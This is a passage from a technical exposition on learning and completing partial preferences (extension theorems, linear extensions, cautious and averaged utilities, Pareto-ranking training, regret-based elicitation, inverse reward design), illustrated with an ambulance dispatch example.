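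Fitting such a model is harder than fitting Bradley–Terry. A "cannot compare" answer is likely if the first trajectory is much faster and less safe, or much slower and safer, but unlikely halfway between, where the trajectories are equally good. The quality of the fit can therefore have several separate peaks, and an algorithm that improves its estimate step by step may stop at the wrong one. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, every sensible model of the four answers has this difficulty.

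They bound the error in the predicted answers under assumptions that include utilities being linear in known features of a trajectory. If the algorithm finds the best fit, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of comparisons, so four times as much data roughly halves it. If the algorithm stops at a local optimum that is not the best fit, the bound has an additional term that is proportional to how often the person answers "cannot compare", and more data will not remove it. With two objectives, an efficient procedure can find the best fit. It is not known whether one exists for three or more.

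A designer can predict people's answers accurately without having found their objectives. If there are two objectives and the comparisons are varied enough, the method can recover the objectives, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. It can also find policies that are best for some weighting of the true objectives, though it may miss other such policies.

With three objectives, the uncertainty is much greater because the model uses only the sum and spread of the δs. Suppose one trajectory is better than another by 7, 1 and 1. The sum is 9, and the squared distances from the average add up to 24. Differences of −1, 5 and 5 give the same two figures, so the model would predict the same answers, even though the first trajectory is now worse on one objective instead of better on all three. The designer can still find the policy with the highest total across the objectives, but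 Drago and colleagues can guarantee only approximately that the other policies the method recommends are undominated. For more than three objectives, they describe what the method can identify beyond that total as vacuous.

The method also assumes that people answer "cannot compare" because their objectives conflict. They may also give this answer because a clip is confusing or leaves out something they need to know. The constant β accounts for some of these answers, but only if they are equally common for every pair. For example, if the dispatcher finds flood scenarios hard to picture, the model may show a conflict between speed and safety when the dispatcher only needed a better description.

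## Ways to complete a partial preference

Dominance leaves the dispatcher's three standby rules unranked, but the ambulance has to wait somewhere. One way to decide is to complete the preference by adding the missing rankings. The completion must keep the dispatcher's strict rankings strict, since otherwise total indifference would complete every preference.

### When a completion exists

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that a transitive strict ranking with gaps always has a completion. As Bossert and Suzumura (2009) recount in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, Kenneth Arrow stated a version for preferences that include ties, and Bengt Hansson proved it in 1968. For finitely many options, Lahiri (2002) gives a short proof in *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications*, which also works as a method:

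1. Put every option that no other option beats in the top tier.
2. Remove those options and repeat with the rest until none are left.
3. Rank the options by tier, treating those in the same tier as equally good.

There is always an unbeaten option. If we start at any option and keep moving to a strictly better one, transitivity ensures that we never return to an option we have left, so we must eventually stop at an unbeaten one. The tiers also respect every strict ranking. If x is strictly better than y, y can't enter a tier while x remains, so x ends up in a higher tier.

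The result depends on whether we start with the best options or the worst. Suppose the endings are a (both districts), b⁺ and b (only the north, with b⁺ a minute sooner), c (only the south) and d (neither). The dispatcher can't rank c against b⁺ or b. Removing the best remaining options first puts c level with b⁺ and above b. Removing the worst first puts c level with b and below b⁺. Both are completions, and the dispatcher's preference gives no reason to choose one over the other.

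With infinitely many options, such as all the lotteries over these endings, there may be no unbeaten option for the method to start with. The general proof adds missing rankings instead. When we rank x above y, we also rank everything at least as good as x above everything that y is at least as good as. This could cause a contradiction only if y were already at least as good as x. So if no more rankings can be added without contradiction, the relation must be complete. The axiom of choice guarantees that such a relation exists, but not that anyone can construct it.

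A designer's record often isn't transitive, because nobody has asked about every pair. Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that a relation has a completion if and only if it contains no cycle with a strict step. Congruence and GARP, the tests for consistent choice, rule out the same kind of cycle.

People who overlook small differences can easily fail this condition. A dispatcher might call arrival times of 8 and 8½ minutes equally good, and 8½ and 9 minutes equally good, but prefer 8 minutes to 9. If the designer records the first two answers as ties, they form a cycle with the strict preference, so no completion exists. If the designer records them as gaps, only the strict preference remains, and it can be completed.

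### How many completions there are

A designer can fill any single gap in either direction, as *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) derives from Suzumura's theorem. By Arrow's version of the theorem, if the preference ranks no two options in some set, the designer can put the whole set in any order and still complete the rest. But filling one gap may settle others. For example, a designer who ranks c above b⁺ must also rank c above b.

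The number of completions grows very quickly. Suppose the service adds an eastern district, and the dispatcher prefers one ending to another only if the ambulance reaches the same districts and at least one more. There are eight endings. Every linear extension (a completion without ties) ranks reaching all three districts first and reaching none last, so we only need to order the six endings in between.

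The second and third places must go to endings with two districts, because each ending with one district is worse than two of those. We can fill those places in 3 × 2 = 6 ways. Suppose they go to north–south and north–east. Of the remaining four endings, south–east must come before south and east, which can follow in either order, and north can go in any of four positions. That gives 2 × 4 = 8 ways, so there are 6 × 8 = 48 linear extensions. With four districts there are 1,680,384, and with five about 15 billion billion.

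Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting linear extensions is #P-complete, so a fast method would also solve a large class of counting problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. Dittmer and Pak (2020) proved in *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets* that this remains true even if no chain of strict rankings contains more than two options. According to Kangas, Hankala and colleagues (2016) in *Counting Linear Extensions of Sparse Posets*, the general method available at the time took a number of steps proportional to n·2ⁿ for n options, which is about 20 million for 20 options and 7 × 10¹⁹ for 60. Randomised algorithms can estimate the count much faster, and an estimate is enough for most purposes.

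### Completing a preference over gambles

The extension theorems guarantee only completeness and transitivity. If the options are lotteries, an arbitrary completion may violate the independence axiom even when the original preference satisfies it.

The two utility functions that represent the dispatcher's preference both assign 1 to a and 0 to d. The first assigns .8 to b and .4 to c, and the second assigns .4 to b and .8 to c. The functions therefore disagree about how to rank b and c, and also about how to rank a gamble with an even chance of b or d against one with an even chance of c or d. A designer could rank b above c but the gamble on c above the gamble on b. Adding these two rankings creates no cycle, so by Suzumura's theorem some completion contains both. But any such completion violates independence, which requires the gambles to be ranked in the same order as b and c.

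Suppose the ambulance has an even chance of breaking down, which would result in d. Because of the conflict, the designer would plan to reach the south, then want to reach the north once the ambulance turned out to be working. This completion violates even the half of the independence axiom that Colaço Carr and colleagues used to guarantee an optimal policy.

The designer can avoid this by completing the preference with a single utility function, because expected utility always satisfies independence. If L is at least as good as M under every function in the set, this remains true whichever one the designer picks. However, it may turn a strict ranking into a tie. A gamble with an 80% chance of a and a 20% chance of d is strictly better than b for certain, since the gamble scores .8 under both functions while b scores .8 and .4. If the designer uses only the first function, the two become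 equally good. A weighted average of the functions preserves the strict rankings, as long as each has some weight:

v = w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂, with w strictly between 0 and 1

This gives b a utility of .4 + .4w and c a utility of .8 − .4w. Every expected-utility completion of this preference has the same form, so the designer only has to choose w. b is better than c if w is above ½ and worse if w is below ½.

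### Caution

A cautious rule values each option by the worst assessment that the person considers possible. Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni and colleagues developed such a rule for unknown probabilities in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2009). They start with a set C of probability distributions over the possible states of the world. In the partial preference, one act is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in C. The completed preference ranks each act f by its lowest expected utility:

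V(f) = the smallest, over all p in C, of Σ p(s)·u(f(s)), summing over the states s

Two principles connect the partial preference to the completed one. Consistency requires the completed preference to keep the rankings of the partial one. Caution requires it to rank a certain outcome at least as high as an uncertain act, unless the partial preference already ranks the act at least as high as the outcome. As *Objective rationality* (2016) explains, consistency ensures that both preferences use the same utility function, and caution ensures that they use the same set of probabilities.

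For example, suppose the bridge route is worth 1 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, while the long road is worth .6 either way. The dispatcher puts the chance that the bridge is open between .5 and .9. The partial preference leaves the routes unranked, but the cautious rule scores the bridge route at .5 and chooses the long road. It would make the same choice if the range were .5 to .99, because it uses only the lower end.

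The same idea applies when the person doesn't know which utility function to use. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2013), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, study gambles for money. A gamble's certainty equivalent under a utility function u is the sure amount that is just as good. The rule takes the smallest of these amounts:

V(L) = the smallest, over all u in the set, of the certainty equivalent of L under u

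It uses certainty equivalents because utility functions have no common scale. Doubling every number in the dispatcher's second function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it raises the smaller of b's two utilities from .4 to .8, while c's stays at .4. A rule that compared raw utilities would then rank b above c only because the scale had changed. Certainty equivalents are amounts of money, so rescaling doesn't affect them. In the ambulance case, the designer can instead use the equivalent chance of reaching both districts, which amounts to fixing u(a) = 1 and u(d) = 0.

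On this scale, b and c are each worth .4, but an even chance of b or c is worth .6 under both functions. Under the cautious rule, a coin toss between two equally good options is therefore better than either option, which violates independence. The rule can also turn a strict ranking into a tie. A gamble with a 40% chance of a and a 60% chance of d is worth .4 under both functions, so b is strictly better than this gamble in the partial preference but only equally good under the cautious rule.

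There is some reason to think people do fill gaps this way. A sure amount of money is its own certainty equivalent under every utility function, so caution never lowers its value. The rule can therefore explain why people are attracted to certain outcomes. In *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), the same three economists extend the approach to explain loss aversion and the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay for it. For example, a cautious dispatcher who thinks an extra crew is worth between $50,000 and $80,000 would pay at most $50,000 to hire the crew, but would want at least $80,000 to give it up.

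Economists have reason to model this behaviour, but a designer has less reason to copy it. The dispatcher's completed preference depends on whether the service already has the crew. It also depends heavily on the most extreme function in the set. If the designer adds a third function that gives b a utility of .1, the value of b falls from .4 to .1, however implausible that function is.

### Averaging

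Averaging allows the designer to give more plausible functions more weight. If function uᵢ has weight wᵢ, and the weights are positive and sum to 1, the completed utility is

v(x) = Σ wᵢ·uᵢ(x)

This extends the weighted average from the two-function example to any number of functions. It satisfies independence and keeps every strict ranking. With equal weights, b and c both get a utility of .6 in the dispatcher's case, so the gap becomes a tie.

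The weights mean little until the designer has chosen a scale for each function. Suppose we fix u(b) = 1 instead of u(a) = 1, keeping u(d) = 0. The first function then has u(a) = 1.25 and u(c) = 0.5, and the second has u(a) = 2.5 and u(c) = 2. Their equal-weights average is 1.875 for a, 1 for b and 1.25 for c, so c is now better than b. If we fix u(c) = 1 instead and keep the weights equal, b is better than c.

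If the designer has only a partial ranking, with no utilities, they can instead average over its linear extensions. They can score each option by its average position, or rank one option above another if most extensions do. In the example with three districts, reaching two of them ranks above reaching only the third in 44 of the 48 extensions. The average therefore favours reaching more districts, although the dispatcher may think that northern calls are far more urgent than the others. Giving every extension the same weight is a substantive view about what matters, even though it looks neutral.

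Average positions also depend on which options the designer lists. With b⁺, b and c between a and d, there are three linear extensions, because c can go above, between or below the other two. On average, c is below b⁺. If the designer adds b⁺⁺, in which the ambulance arrives another minute sooner, there are four extensions. Then c and b⁺ have the same average position, even though nobody has learned anything new about either of them.

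Brightwell and Winkler proved that exactly calculating an option's average position, or the share of linear extensions that put x above y, is as hard as counting the extensions. The designer can instead estimate both from a random sample of extensions. But average positions are only ordinal, so using them as utilities for gambles would add assumptions about how far apart the options are.

### Least-squares fitting

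The rules so far use only rankings or sets of utilities, but people can often say how strongly they prefer one option to another. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Stuart Armstrong uses this information to try to combine a person's scattered and sometimes conflicting preferences into one utility function. What Armstrong calls a "partial preference" comes from a single mental model, such as "the more people smile, the better", and applies only to some of the options. Its weight represents both how much better one option is and how much the ranking matters to the person.

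Suppose comparison i ranks option Hᵢ above Gᵢ with weight wᵢ. If no other comparison involves either option, the gap between their utilities should be wᵢ. When comparisons conflict, the method finds the utility function U that minimises

E(U) = Σ wᵢ·[wᵢ − (U(Hᵢ) − U(Gᵢ))]²

(If one mental model gives several comparisons, the method averages their squared errors before applying the weight.)

For example, suppose the dispatcher ranks an early meal break above a midway one, midway above late, and early above late, all with weight 1. Let x be the gap between early and midway, and y the gap between midway and late. We have to minimise

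(1 − x)² + (1 − y)² + (1 − x − y)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x + y = 2 and x + 2y = 2, so x and y are both 2/3. If we give midway a utility of 0, early gets 2/3 and late gets −2/3. The gap between early and late is 4/3, a compromise between the 2 we get by adding the first two comparisons and the 1 the dispatcher gave directly.

However, a compromise between strengths can reverse a ranking. Suppose the dispatcher gives midway over late a weight of 3, and the other two weights are still 1. The equations become 2x + y = 2 and x + 4y = 10, so x is −2/7 and y is 18/7. The dispatcher ranked early above midway, and the three rankings are consistent, but the fitted utility puts midway above early, so it isn't a completion. The designer can prevent this by requiring U(Hᵢ) to be higher than U(Gᵢ) in every comparison. *Toy model piece #1*, an earlier version of the proposal, builds the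 rankings into the calculation in a similar way.

When no chain of comparisons connects two groups of options, the formula doesn't determine how their utilities compare. Armstrong's solution is to give each group the same average utility. This produces what Armstrong calls "very odd" values in the example of a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. The robot prefers the eggs not to move along a conveyor belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. Equalising the averages gives eggs on some parts of the belt a positive value, although common sense suggests that it should never be positive. The odd values disappear once the robot has a strong enough preference that only its preferences about the sorting bins should count.

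A reader of the earlier version raised a more serious case. Someone might prefer more social contact when everybody's basic needs are met, and a better safety net when living in extreme poverty. No comparison connects the two sets of worlds, so the method gives the good worlds and the terrible ones the same average utility. Armstrong replied that we should add the missing preference for worlds without extreme poverty. This works only if the designer notices that the preference is missing.

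Another reader showed that near-duplicates can change the result. Suppose the person ranks four options A to D from worst to best, and separately ranks X, Y and Z from worst to best. The earlier version spaces each group evenly around zero, so D gets 3 and Z gets 2. Adding two almost identical copies of X just below it brings the second group to five members and raises Z to 4, above D. In reply, Armstrong proposed treating the tiny differences between copies as a separate preference with a very low weight. The designer then has to decide which differences are tiny, which is part of what the method was supposed to learn.

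In the ambulance case, if the rankings a over b, a over c, b over d and c over d all have the same weight, least squares gives b and c the same utility. Like averaging with equal weights, it treats a lack of evidence about two options as evidence that they are equally good.

### Learning without choosing a completion

A learner can sometimes train on a partial preference without completing it. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) propose POLPO, a method for training language models to write programs or follow instructions. Several automatic tests check each response. One response ranks above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more, and all other pairs stay unranked.

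Suppose program 1 passes the first two of three tests, program 2 passes only the third, and program 3 passes only the first. The tests rank program 1 above program 3 and leave program 2 unranked against both. The usual ways of turning test results into a single reward either lose part of this ranking or add to it. A reward for passing every test gives all three programs zero, so it loses the ranking of program 1 above program 3. A reward for the share of tests passed keeps that ranking but also puts program 1 above program 2 and ties programs 2 and 3.

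POLPO gives each response y a score, s = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]. This measures how much more likely the model in training, π, is to produce y than a fixed reference model, π₀. The Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings, turns the scores into a probability for each complete ranking. It fills first place with probability proportional to exp(s), then fills second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Training minimises

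−ln Σ P(σ), summing over all linear extensions σ of the partial ranking

In the example there are three linear extensions, because program 2 can go anywhere. If exp(s) is 2 for program 1, 3 for program 2 and 1 for program 3, their probabilities are:

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2/6 × 3/4 | .25 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2/6 × 1/4 | .08 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3/6 × 2/3 | .33 |

The sum is 2/3, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that program 1 beats program 3. Program 2's score cancels out, so these comparisons don't move it in either direction.

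Counting linear extensions is hard in general, but the coding experiments compared only eight responses at a time, so the method could calculate the sum exactly by working through subsets of the responses. This calculation added less than 0.1% to the training time.

Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on a small programming task with 60 tests, running it five times on each of three target programs. In all 15 runs, it reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program after about 100,000 attempts. The standard method GRPO, with the share of tests passed as its reward, reached that level in only seven of 15 runs, even with 512,000 attempts. For one target, this reward led to programs that passed 98% of the tests on average but almost never passed the test for the number 33, which required a special case.

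The next table shows the percentage of problems on which language models passed every test, for two sets of programming problems (MBPP and APPS) and one of instructions with several constraints (IFM5):

| Training signal | MBPP, small model | MBPP, larger model | APPS | IFM5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests passed or not (GRPO) | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 |
| Share of tests passed (GRPO) | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 57.1 |
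| Partial ranking, pair by pair | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 |
| Partial ranking, summed (POLPO) | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 |

POLPO came first in each column, but some of the differences are small. The APPS figures come from a single training run and the others from three. On IFM5, using the partial ranking one pair at a time gave almost all of the improvement over GRPO, so the sum over linear extensions seems to have contributed little there.

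No person made any of these comparisons. A program that passes every test is at least as good as any other, so the learner can aim for it without deciding which failures are worse. The ambulance example has no such option, because no standby rule guarantees reaching both districts. The trained model also fills the gaps in the preference, because its scores are numbers and so rank program 2 somewhere, but the method doesn't use the tests to decide where. If no response in a group ranks above another, the learner learns nothing from that group.

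### Should the gaps be filled?

A ranking may be missing from the designer's data because nobody has asked about it. Filling the gap is then a guess that further questions could confirm or correct. But a ranking may also be missing because the dispatcher has, for example, thought carefully about b, b⁺ and c and concluded that c is neither better nor worse than b or b⁺.

No completion is consistent with that conclusion. If a completion doesn't rank c above b, it ranks b at least as high as c. It must then rank b⁺ above c, because b⁺ is better than b. So every completion contains at least one strict ranking that the dispatcher has considered and rejected.

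The added rankings can also affect decisions largely unrelated to the original gap. Suppose the designer sets w = .75 in the weighted average of the two utility functions, so that b is worth .7 and c .5. The completed preference then ranks b for certain above a gamble with a 39% chance of reaching both districts and a 61% chance of reaching only the south. The designer ranked b over c to settle one choice, and that ranking now justifies giving up a 39% chance of saving everyone.

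One reply is that the designer has to choose something, and can use a completion as a tool, like a rule for breaking ties, without claiming that the completed preference belongs to the dispatcher. This seems right for a single decision between options the dispatcher has left unranked. It is less convincing if the designer stores the completed utility function and uses it later without recording which rankings came from the dispatcher.

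A stronger reply is that the dispatcher's preferences ought to be complete, because gaps in them can lead to a guaranteed loss. This adapts the "money pump" argument against cyclic preferences. Bossert and Suzumura quote an example by Howard Raiffa in which Mr Jones prefers property A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, he pays a small premium to exchange it for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A, which leaves him with his original property and less money.

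The version for gaps needs only two exchanges. Suppose an ambulance is heading north and will achieve b⁺. The dispatcher can send it south instead, which would lead to c. Neither outcome is better, so switching seems permissible. The dispatcher can then send it north again, but the detour has added a minute, so the result would now be b. Neither b nor c is better, so this switch seems permissible too. The dispatcher ends up with b, having given up b⁺, which was better in every respect that matters. If the dispatcher's preference were complete, strict preferences would rule out at least one of the two switches.

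Mr Jones's strict preferences give him a reason to make every trade, whereas the dispatcher's preferences only permit the switches. The dispatcher may therefore incur a loss, but a suitable rule for choosing can prevent it.

One such rule is to give up an option only for something at least as good. Bossert and Suzumura show that under this rule, a person is safe from money pumps exactly when their preference meets Suzumura's condition, which allows gaps. The dispatcher would refuse to send the ambulance south, because c isn't at least as good as b⁺. The drawback is that the rule strongly favours whichever option comes first. A dispatcher whose ambulance was already heading south would refuse to send it north for the same reason.

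A second, less restrictive rule is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. The dispatcher may send the ambulance south, but may not then choose b, because b is worse than the b⁺ they gave up. A dispatcher who follows this rule never ends up with something worse than an option they had earlier, whatever the sequence of offers.

Defenders of completeness object that this rule makes the past matter too much. Two dispatchers with the same preferences, both choosing between b and c, may have to act differently because one of them once had b⁺, which neither can now choose. Defenders may also ask why a dispatcher who sees nothing wrong with b or c should feel bound by an earlier choice. But the dispatcher is choosing a sequence of actions as well as an ending, and the sequence that leads to b is worse than carrying on north. Someone who knew all the offers in advance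 could see this and would never choose that sequence.

A designer can use a rule that depends on the past, since policies can depend on it too, but the policy needs a record of which options the dispatcher has turned down. After the switch from b⁺ to c, a policy that follows this rule ranks c above b, although the dispatcher's preference still doesn't rank them.

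## Choosing a design under partial or completed preferences

We can now work out which standby rule the designer should adopt. We keep the scale on which reaching both districts (a) is worth 1 and reaching neither (d) is worth 0. Let x be the utility of reaching only the north (b), and y the utility of reaching only the south (c). The dispatcher's choices between endings show only that x and y lie between 0 and 1. The expected utilities are:

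- Wait north: .30 + .50x
- Wait south: .30 + .50y
- Wait between: .32 + .22(x + y)
- Toss a coin between north and south: .30 + .25(x + y)

### Solving the ambulance example

A completion gives x and y definite values, so each rule's expected utility can be calculated. Suppose the designer ranks b above c and spaces the four endings evenly, so that x = 2/3 and y = 1/3. Ranking c above b swaps these values, and averaging the two completions gives x = y = 1/2. The first three rows of the table show the resulting expected utilities. The last two rows show each rule's lowest possible expected utility and its maximum regret when the preference is left incomplete.

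| | Wait north | Wait south | Wait between | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2/3, y = 1/3 | .633 | .467 | .540 | .550 |
| x = 1/3, y = 2/3 | .467 | .633 | .540 | .550 |
| x = y = 1/2 | .550 | .550 | .540 | .550 |
| Lowest expected utility | .30 | .30 | .32 | .30 |
| Maximum regret | .50 | .50 | .26 | .25 |

The first completion selects north and the second selects south. Under the third, north and south tie, slightly ahead of waiting between the districts. A designer who wants the best worst case will have the ambulance wait between the districts, because that rule does best when x and y are close to 0. The probabilities and the dispatcher's choices are the same in every row, so where the ambulance waits depends on how the designer handles the gap.

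A rule's maximum regret is the most it could fall short of the best rule. For waiting north, this occurs when x is near 0 and y is near 1. Waiting north then scores .30 and waiting south .80, so the regret approaches .50. Waiting between falls furthest short of north when x is near 1 and y is near 0, where it scores .54 and north scores .80. The coin toss scores .55 in that case, so its maximum regret is .25. No other mixture of the three rules has a lower maximum. Across the two extreme cases, north and south each average .55 and between averages .54, while the best rule scores .80 in both. Any mixture therefore has an average regret of at least .25, and its maximum regret can't be lower than its average.

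In this example, gathering more information helps far more than choosing the right criterion. If all pairs of x and y are equally likely, waiting north, waiting south and tossing a coin each average .55, and waiting between averages .54. A designer who knew which rule was best would average about .63.

### Optimising for the worst case

With many policies and many outcomes, the designer can't find the worst case by eye. The general problem is to find the policy with the highest value of

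the smallest, over all u in the set, of Σ D^π(i)·u(i), summing over the outcomes i

This approach is called preference robust optimisation. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) gives two reasons a designer may have a set of utilities instead of one. There may be too little information to identify the person's preference, or the decision may involve several people who can't agree.

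Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, define the set of utility functions by linear conditions, such as that the person prefers certain lotteries to others or is risk averse. A preference between two lotteries gives one half-space of utility functions, and risk aversion requires the utility of $50,000 to be at least halfway between those of $0 and $100,000. With finitely many outcomes, the set then has flat sides, and a policy's lowest expected utility occurs at one of the set's corners. This makes the problem a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

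Suppose the dispatcher prefers an even chance of b or c to an even chance of a or d. This means that x + y is at least 1, so the corners of the set are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let p, q and r be the probabilities with which the designer uses north, south and between. The linear program is to maximise t subject to

.80p + .30q + .54r ≥ t

.30p + .80q + .54r ≥ t

.80p + .80q + .76r ≥ t

where p, q and r are at least 0 and sum to 1. The solution is p = q = 1/2, with t = .55. The dispatcher's answer has therefore changed the worst-case choice from waiting between to tossing a coin. (Without the coin, waiting between is still the best choice, with a guarantee of .54.)

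A larger problem may have too many corners to list. The designer can instead use linear programming duality, which replaces the search for the worst utility with a search for weights on the conditions. For example, the coin toss scores .30 + .25(x + y), and multiplying the condition x + y ≥ 1 by a weight of .25 shows that the score is at least .55. The program chooses the policy and the weights together to maximise this guaranteed score.

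For gambles with money prizes, Armbruster and Delage also show how to maximise the lowest certainty equivalent, the quantity the cautious completion uses. Later models have relaxed some of their assumptions. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) describes one that takes the worst case over the probabilities as well as the utilities, and another that allows for choices like those in Allais's example.

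Some methods find the worst-case utilities before choosing a design. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2024) ranks emergency suppliers for a severe rainstorm in Zhengzhou, China, using the opinions of several experts on several attributes. The first stage finds a worst-case utility function for each expert and attribute, and the second optimises the weights given to the experts and attributes. Fixing the utilities first makes the second stage simpler, but it amounts to completing the preference. It would not work for the ambulance once we know that x + y is at least 1, because the worst case then depends on where the ambulance waits. It is (0, 1) for waiting north and (1, 0) for waiting south.

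Critics usually say that worst-case optimisation is too conservative. Before the dispatcher answered, it selected waiting between, which is the best of the three rules for only 2.4% of the possible pairs of values. When x and y can vary independently, it also uses only the lower end of each range, as the cautious completion does. For example, if x is between .5 and .6 and y is between .4 and 1, it chooses north.

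### Minimising regret

Maximum regret takes the upper bounds into account because a policy's regret depends on how well the other policies could do. In the last example, waiting north could fall short of waiting south by .25, but the reverse shortfall is at most .10, so minimising maximum regret favours waiting south.

It also guarantees the designer that a policy with a maximum regret of .10 is at most .10 worse than any other policy, whichever utility in the set is the true one.

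The coin toss's guarantee applies only before the coin lands. If it lands north, the ambulance waits there, and the maximum regret for that shift is again .50. A dispatcher who has to explain one bad night may find the earlier guarantee unconvincing. Over many shifts, though, tossing a coin each night will keep the average regret close to the guaranteed one.

A more serious objection is that regret depends on which other policies are available. If the only rules are north and between, their maximum regrets are .24 and .26, so the designer should choose north. Adding south raises north's maximum regret to .50, so the designer should switch to the between rule. A defender of regret can reply that waiting north gives up more when the ambulance could have waited south. But the designer must then be careful about which policies to include, since even a policy that nobody would adopt can affect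 the result.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extend the method to policies with many steps. In a Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The designer knows these probabilities, but knows only a range for the reward of each action in each state. Let f list how often a policy can be expected to take each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value under a reward function r is r·f, and its maximum regret is

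the largest, over all policies g and all possible r, of r·g − r·f

The method finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret by building up a list of challenges, each consisting of a reward function and the best policy under it:

1. Find the policy with the lowest maximum regret against the challenges on the list so far.
2. Find the reward function under which this policy has the most regret, considering all the possible ones.
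3. If this regret is no higher than the figure from the first step, stop. Otherwise, add the new challenge to the list and repeat.

The second step is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier found exact calculation feasible only for small problems. Allowing these variables to take fractional values made the calculation much faster and changed the resulting regret by well under 10% on average. Worst-case optimisation takes less computation because it needs only a pair of linear programs.

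### Asking questions until regret is small

The designer can also use regret to choose the next question and decide when to stop asking. Regan and Boutilier ask whether a particular reward is at least some number, which the designer can rephrase as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. For each reward, they multiply the width of its remaining range by how often it is earned under either the current policy or the rival policy that causes the most regret. They then ask whether the reward with the highest product is at least the midpoint of its range.

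With the three standby rules and no coin toss, the method starts from waiting between, which has the lowest maximum regret, .26. Its rival is waiting north (waiting south gives the same regret). Waiting north leads to b half the time, so the first question is whether x is at least .5. If the dispatcher says yes, waiting north now has the lowest maximum regret, .25, and its rival is waiting south. Waiting south leads to c half the time, so the second question is whether y is at least .5. If the answer is no, the maximum regret of waiting north falls to zero.

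Those two answers prove that north is the best rule, although x could still be anything from .5 to 1 and y anything from 0 to .5. If the dispatcher had said yes to the second question, waiting between would have had the lowest maximum regret, at .15. The designer would then have had to decide whether another question was worth asking.

Regan and Boutilier first tested the method on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, it reached a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions. It found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 and needed the rest only to prove that the policy was good enough. At the end, the total width of the reward ranges was still 67.8% of its original value. Always halving the widest range reduced the total to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly, because many of its questions had little effect on the choice of policy.

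In a second test, a program divided three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. There were 90 states and ten actions, so 900 combinations of state and action had a reward. Maximum regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the combinations. When Regan and Boutilier used worst-case optimisation to choose the policy and the questions, the questions covered 68% of the combinations and the policies were worse. In the random problems, the regret method gave better worst-case guarantees after the first few questions than worst-case optimisation, which is designed to maximise those guarantees, because the regret method's questions were more informative.

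These results depend on correct answers. A computer answered every question using the true reward function, and one wrong answer would have permanently excluded that function. People may also confuse the reward for a single step with its long-term value, as they seem to have done when judging clips of Enduro. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge both problems but leave them for later work.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

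So far the designer has learned about the dispatcher's utilities from choices. Often someone instead writes down an objective, such as "lose one point for every minute of driving", and the program maximises it. This can go wrong in situations the person didn't think of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the stated objective as evidence about the intended one.

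They assume that people tend to write objectives that work well in the environments they have in mind. For a given intended objective, the probability that someone writes a particular stated one is proportional to

exp(β × the intended value of the behaviour that the stated objective produces in the test environment)

where β is higher for people who are better at writing objectives. We can then use Bayes' rule to work backwards from what the person wrote to what they probably meant.

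Suppose the dispatcher tests the one-point-per-minute objective on dry nights, and it works. The dispatcher may or may not also want to subtract 20 points for driving through floodwater. On a dry night, the ambulance takes the same route with or without this penalty, so the tests provide no evidence about whether the dispatcher wants it. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the tests, they are equally likely afterwards.

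On the first wet night, the ambulance can take a flooded road in 8 minutes or a dry detour in 15. Maximising the stated objective selects the flooded road. If the intended objective includes the penalty of 20 for flooded roads, the flooded road scores −28 and the detour −15. A program that treats the stated objective as evidence of the intended one can detect that the two possible objectives favour different routes, and can then take the detour or ask the dispatcher.

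Omitting the penalty is stronger evidence that the dispatcher doesn't want one if the tests included a flood. Suppose the dispatcher watched the ambulance choose between these two roads and still wrote no penalty. If the only options were a penalty of 0 or 20, and β = .1, the probability that the dispatcher wants the penalty falls from 50% to about 24%. So the inference depends on where the person tested the objective as well as on what they wrote.

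The calculation is hard for realistic problems because it requires working out how the agent would behave under every objective the person might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it with a method for learning from demonstrations. The program finds the behaviour that the stated objective produces in the test environment, treats it as β demonstrations by an expert, and applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

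The method was tested on a simulated robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The objective was written using a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the objective did not mention. A robot that used the stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted avoided lava much better than one that maximised the objective literally. It did so even when its sensors had no specific signal for lava, although the task was much harder when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target.

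The robot could avoid lava only because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made it plan for the worst of a sample of possible objectives. Maximising the average over the possible objectives is the same as maximising a single average objective, so it doesn't account for the uncertainty. If the flood penalty has a 10% probability of being 20 and is otherwise zero, the average penalty is 2, and the ambulance will drive through the flood.

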